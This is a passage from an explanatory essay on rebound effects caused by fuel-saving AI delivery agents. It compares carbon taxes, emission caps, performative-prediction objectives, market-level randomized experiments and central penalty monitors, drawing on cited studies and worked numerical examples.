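The 37.5-cent tax removes the rebound completely. It has the same effect on orders as the long waits, but the government collects $600,000 a day, which it can return to the public. By the welfare objection, however, the tax should equal the harm, which is 30 cents here whatever the agents do, even if some rebound remains. At that rate, fuel use with cost-cutting agents is slightly higher than before, but customers value the extra deliveries at more than their full cost, including the harm.

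Freire-González and Ho (2022), in *Policy strategies to tackle rebound effects*, used a general equilibrium model of Catalonia with 64 industries to simulate policies that do aim for zero rebound. They made energy 5% more productive in every industry at no cost. Without further policy, energy rebound was 83% in the first year, passed 100% in the third and reached 161% in the twentieth. Carbon rebound was lower, rising from 50% to 125%, partly because some electricity came from renewable sources. They then looked for the policy that would cancel energy rebound in each year.

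| Policy | Level needed in year 1 | Level needed in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | €5.60 per ton | €9.35 per ton |
| Tax on energy production | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Cap on emissions from six industries | 12.70 million tons | 20.55 million tons |
| Households move spending from energy to other goods | 4.5% of their budget | 8.6% |
| Households move spending from goods to services | 1% | 1.9% |

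These taxes are low, and the economy still grows. If the government taxes energy production, GDP in year 20 is 0.77% higher than it would be without the efficiency gain, compared with 0.60% higher if the government does nothing. In the model, the government uses the revenue to cut other taxes, which raises investment. Depending on the policy, GDP takes 4 to 15 years to overtake its level under efficiency gains alone.

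There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. Freire-González and Ho write that the 5% gain happens every year, which would compound to 165% over 20 years. But their rebound formula uses 5% throughout, and a GDP gain of 0.6% seems far too small for a gain that large. The results look more like the effects of a single 5% gain. If the gains did compound, the formula understates the potential saving and the later rebound figures mean little.

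The tax rates are also surprisingly low for rebounds of this size. If energy does 5% more work, its price has to rise by 5% before an hour of heat or a kilometre of transport costs as much as it used to, yet a production tax of 1.6% is enough in the model. This is partly because households also pay the tax, even though their own energy use has not become more efficient. Freire-González and Ho cite earlier estimates of 3.76% for Spain and 7–60% for Austria, and Saunders's estimates of more than 300% for some industries. The tax needed to cancel rebound is therefore at least as uncertain as rebound itself.

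A tax equal to the harm requires less information, since the government doesn't have to know the elasticity or the number of agents. But it still has to put a price on the harm, and estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide differ widely. The main objection is that a tax corrects only the harm it covers. A diesel tax does little about vans blocking the kerb, and nothing once depots switch to electric vans. A government would need a separate charge for each serious harm, including those nobody has noticed yet.

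### Caps and their gaps

A cap fixes total fuel use and lets the price adjust. If the government issues permits for 2 million litres a day, the cost-cutting agents can't cause backfire. Permits cost about 39 cents a litre, and deliveries still rise by 25%. Rebound is 100% relative to a world without the agents, because fuel use hasn't fallen. But the extra deliveries do no extra damage through fuel, so the rebound percentage is a poor guide to policy under a cap.

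The regulator has to decide how much total use is acceptable and measure all of it, which is hard to do for irrigation water. The regulator does not need to know the elasticity of demand, though a bad guess about demand can make permits very expensive or worthless.

The main objection is that a cap may cover only part of the economy. In Jarke-Neuert and Perino's (2020) general equilibrium model, where a cap covers emissions from electricity but not from the whole economy, more efficient electric devices always increase total emissions. Under a fixed cap, lower demand for electricity makes permits cheaper but doesn't reduce the number in use, so covered emissions stay the same, while households can spend their savings on goods whose emissions are not capped. Rules that cancel surplus permits weaken this result, and the European Union's carbon market has had such rules since its 2018 reform.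 The equivalent in the delivery market would be a cap on diesel for vans that left out air freight.

### Objectives that anticipate responses

Another approach is to change what the agents optimize. A prediction is "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. The "performative risk" is the model's average loss on those data:

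PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on a single case z. Since θ appears twice, changing the model affects both its predictions and the world in which they are tested.

Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining. This can lead to a "performatively stable" model, which is the best choice for the data it has brought about. That model can differ from the "performatively optimal" one, which has the lowest performative risk. The cost-cutting agents show why. Suppose one planner runs all the depots and wants to minimize total fuel use. Each cell gives daily fuel use in litres.

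| Orders | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| As they are under the old system | 2,000,000 | 1,600,000 |
| As they are under the new system | 2,795,000 | 2,236,000 |

With either set of orders, the new system uses less fuel. A planner who retrains on current orders will therefore adopt it and keep it, so it is stable. But orders change in response to the system, so the planner is really choosing between the old system with old orders, at 2 million litres, and the new system with new orders, at 2.236 million. The old system is optimal for minimizing fuel use, and retraining leads away from it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports a similar failure in a mathematical example, with a range of settings in which methods that look for stable points converge to the highest performative risk instead of the lowest.

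Perdomo and colleagues also prove that if the loss function is suitably curved and the data change only a little when the model changes, retraining converges and the stable and optimal models lie close together. This guarantee doesn't apply to the delivery market, where the data change a lot in response to the model.

A planner has to know D(θ) to minimize performative risk, but Perdomo and colleagues generally expect it to be unknown. For the shop, D(θ) amounts to the demand curve, which the shop could estimate by trying different prices in different places, though a single depot could not.

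A single depot also has little reason to anticipate how customers will respond. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change it can cause in people's data. The paper proves that anticipating responses can improve a firm's result by at most 4LP, where P is this power and L is how strongly the loss depends on the data. If a million customers each order one parcel a day and a depot can add 90 orders, P is 0.00009. If an error of one order costs $1, the depot gains at most $0.00036 per customer by anticipating responses.

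Hardt and colleagues then consider many firms with the same loss function, each anticipating responses to its own model. As the number of firms grows, their equilibrium approaches a stable point, the same as if no firm anticipated responses. If the firms collude, their power adds up and they can reach the optimum. The depots have the same problem as in the baseline. Even if 1,000 independent agents each anticipated their own effect, they would still end up burning 2.236 million litres.

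The main objection to this remedy is that a firm powerful enough to use it can also steer people for its own benefit. Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning what people do from steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. Suppose one company owns all the fuel-saving depots, anticipates demand perfectly and maximizes profit. With an elasticity of 1.5, its most profitable price is three times its cost, or $28.20. Deliveries fall by 79% and fuel use by 83%. This eliminates the rebound, but most customers can no longer afford a delivery. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the warning that firms with high performative power can steer populations towards outcomes more profitable for them.

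When many agents anticipate an outcome or retrain in response to it, they can also destabilize it. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study agents that gradually improve their forecasts of one shared outcome, as hedge funds do with a market price. The agents settle down if they learn slowly enough relative to their combined influence on the outcome. At any fixed learning speed, however, the system can become chaotic once that influence is large enough, for example because more agents have joined.

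In a simpler version, the number of agents alone can determine whether the delay settles. Suppose a ring road has a delay of 20 minutes if no depot avoids it, and each agent lowers the delay by 0.0015 minutes for every minute of delay it forecasts. Each day, the agents forecast the previous day's delay. With 500 agents, the delay settles at 11.4 minutes. With 1,000, a forecast of 8 minutes would be correct, but a forecast of 9 produces a delay of 6.5 minutes, then 10.25, then 4.6, and the swings keep growing. A test with one agent, or even 500, would not reveal these growing swings.

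### Measuring whole deployments

All of these remedies work better if someone knows how large the response is, but the obvious experiment mismeasures it. Suppose the shop switches on the fuel-saving agents at 500 randomly chosen depots and compares them with the other 500. The average cost falls to $9.70, and orders rise by 4.7% at all 1,000 depots. Because the control group responds too, as in the household studies, the comparison shows a fuel saving of exactly 20% and no rebound.

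The shop should instead randomize whole markets. It could divide the country into ten regions of 100 depots, set a separate price in each according to local costs, and switch on every agent in five of them. Orders in those regions would then rise by 9.7% relative to the others. If regional orders otherwise vary by about 3%, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 percentage points, so the effect would be easy to detect. If they vary by 10%, the standard error is 6.3 points and the result could be noise.

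Measured rebound also depends on what the measurement includes. Malmaeus, Hasselström and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing rebound effects in transport policy*, conclude from five case studies that detecting rebound requires looking at the system rather than one sector. Including more of the system can lower the measured rebound. If half of the 97,000 extra deliveries each replace a shopping trip that would have burned a litre of petrol, rebound in the delivery market falls from 39% to about 27%.

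Once the total is known, someone still has to decide what each agent should do about it. The central monitor that Rustagi and Saisubramanian designed for teams of robots divides a joint penalty into shares that add up to the whole, so no part is ignored for falling below a limit. But their formula would work badly for 1,000 depots. Each robot's share depends on a score, which is half the sum of the largest possible joint penalty and the amount by which that robot alone could reduce the current penalty. In a large market, the first amount is far bigger than the second, so all depots would have nearly the same score. If 500 depots ran agents, 500 didn't, and the harm was at its maximum, the depots without agents would receive penalties only 0.2% smaller than the others.

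The monitor also has to be fast. For 100 simulated robots, Rustagi and Saisubramanian's basic method took 4 minutes in the underwater task and 205 minutes in the kitchen task, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. They also point out that penalties calculated for one set of plans give no information about the harm from another, so they trained a model to supply it. This problem is worse in a market, because each new set of plans changes the price, which changes the orders.

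A monitor for the delivery market would need every depot's costs, prices and plans. The shop could collect these if it owned all the depots. If rival firms ran them with agents from different developers, nobody would have all the data or the authority to act on it, and sharing costs and prices among competitors could help them collude. A regulator or statistical agency could hold the data instead, but it could still measure customers' response only after it had happened. By then the depots might have bought more vans and customers might depend on cheap delivery, which would make the growth harder to reverse.
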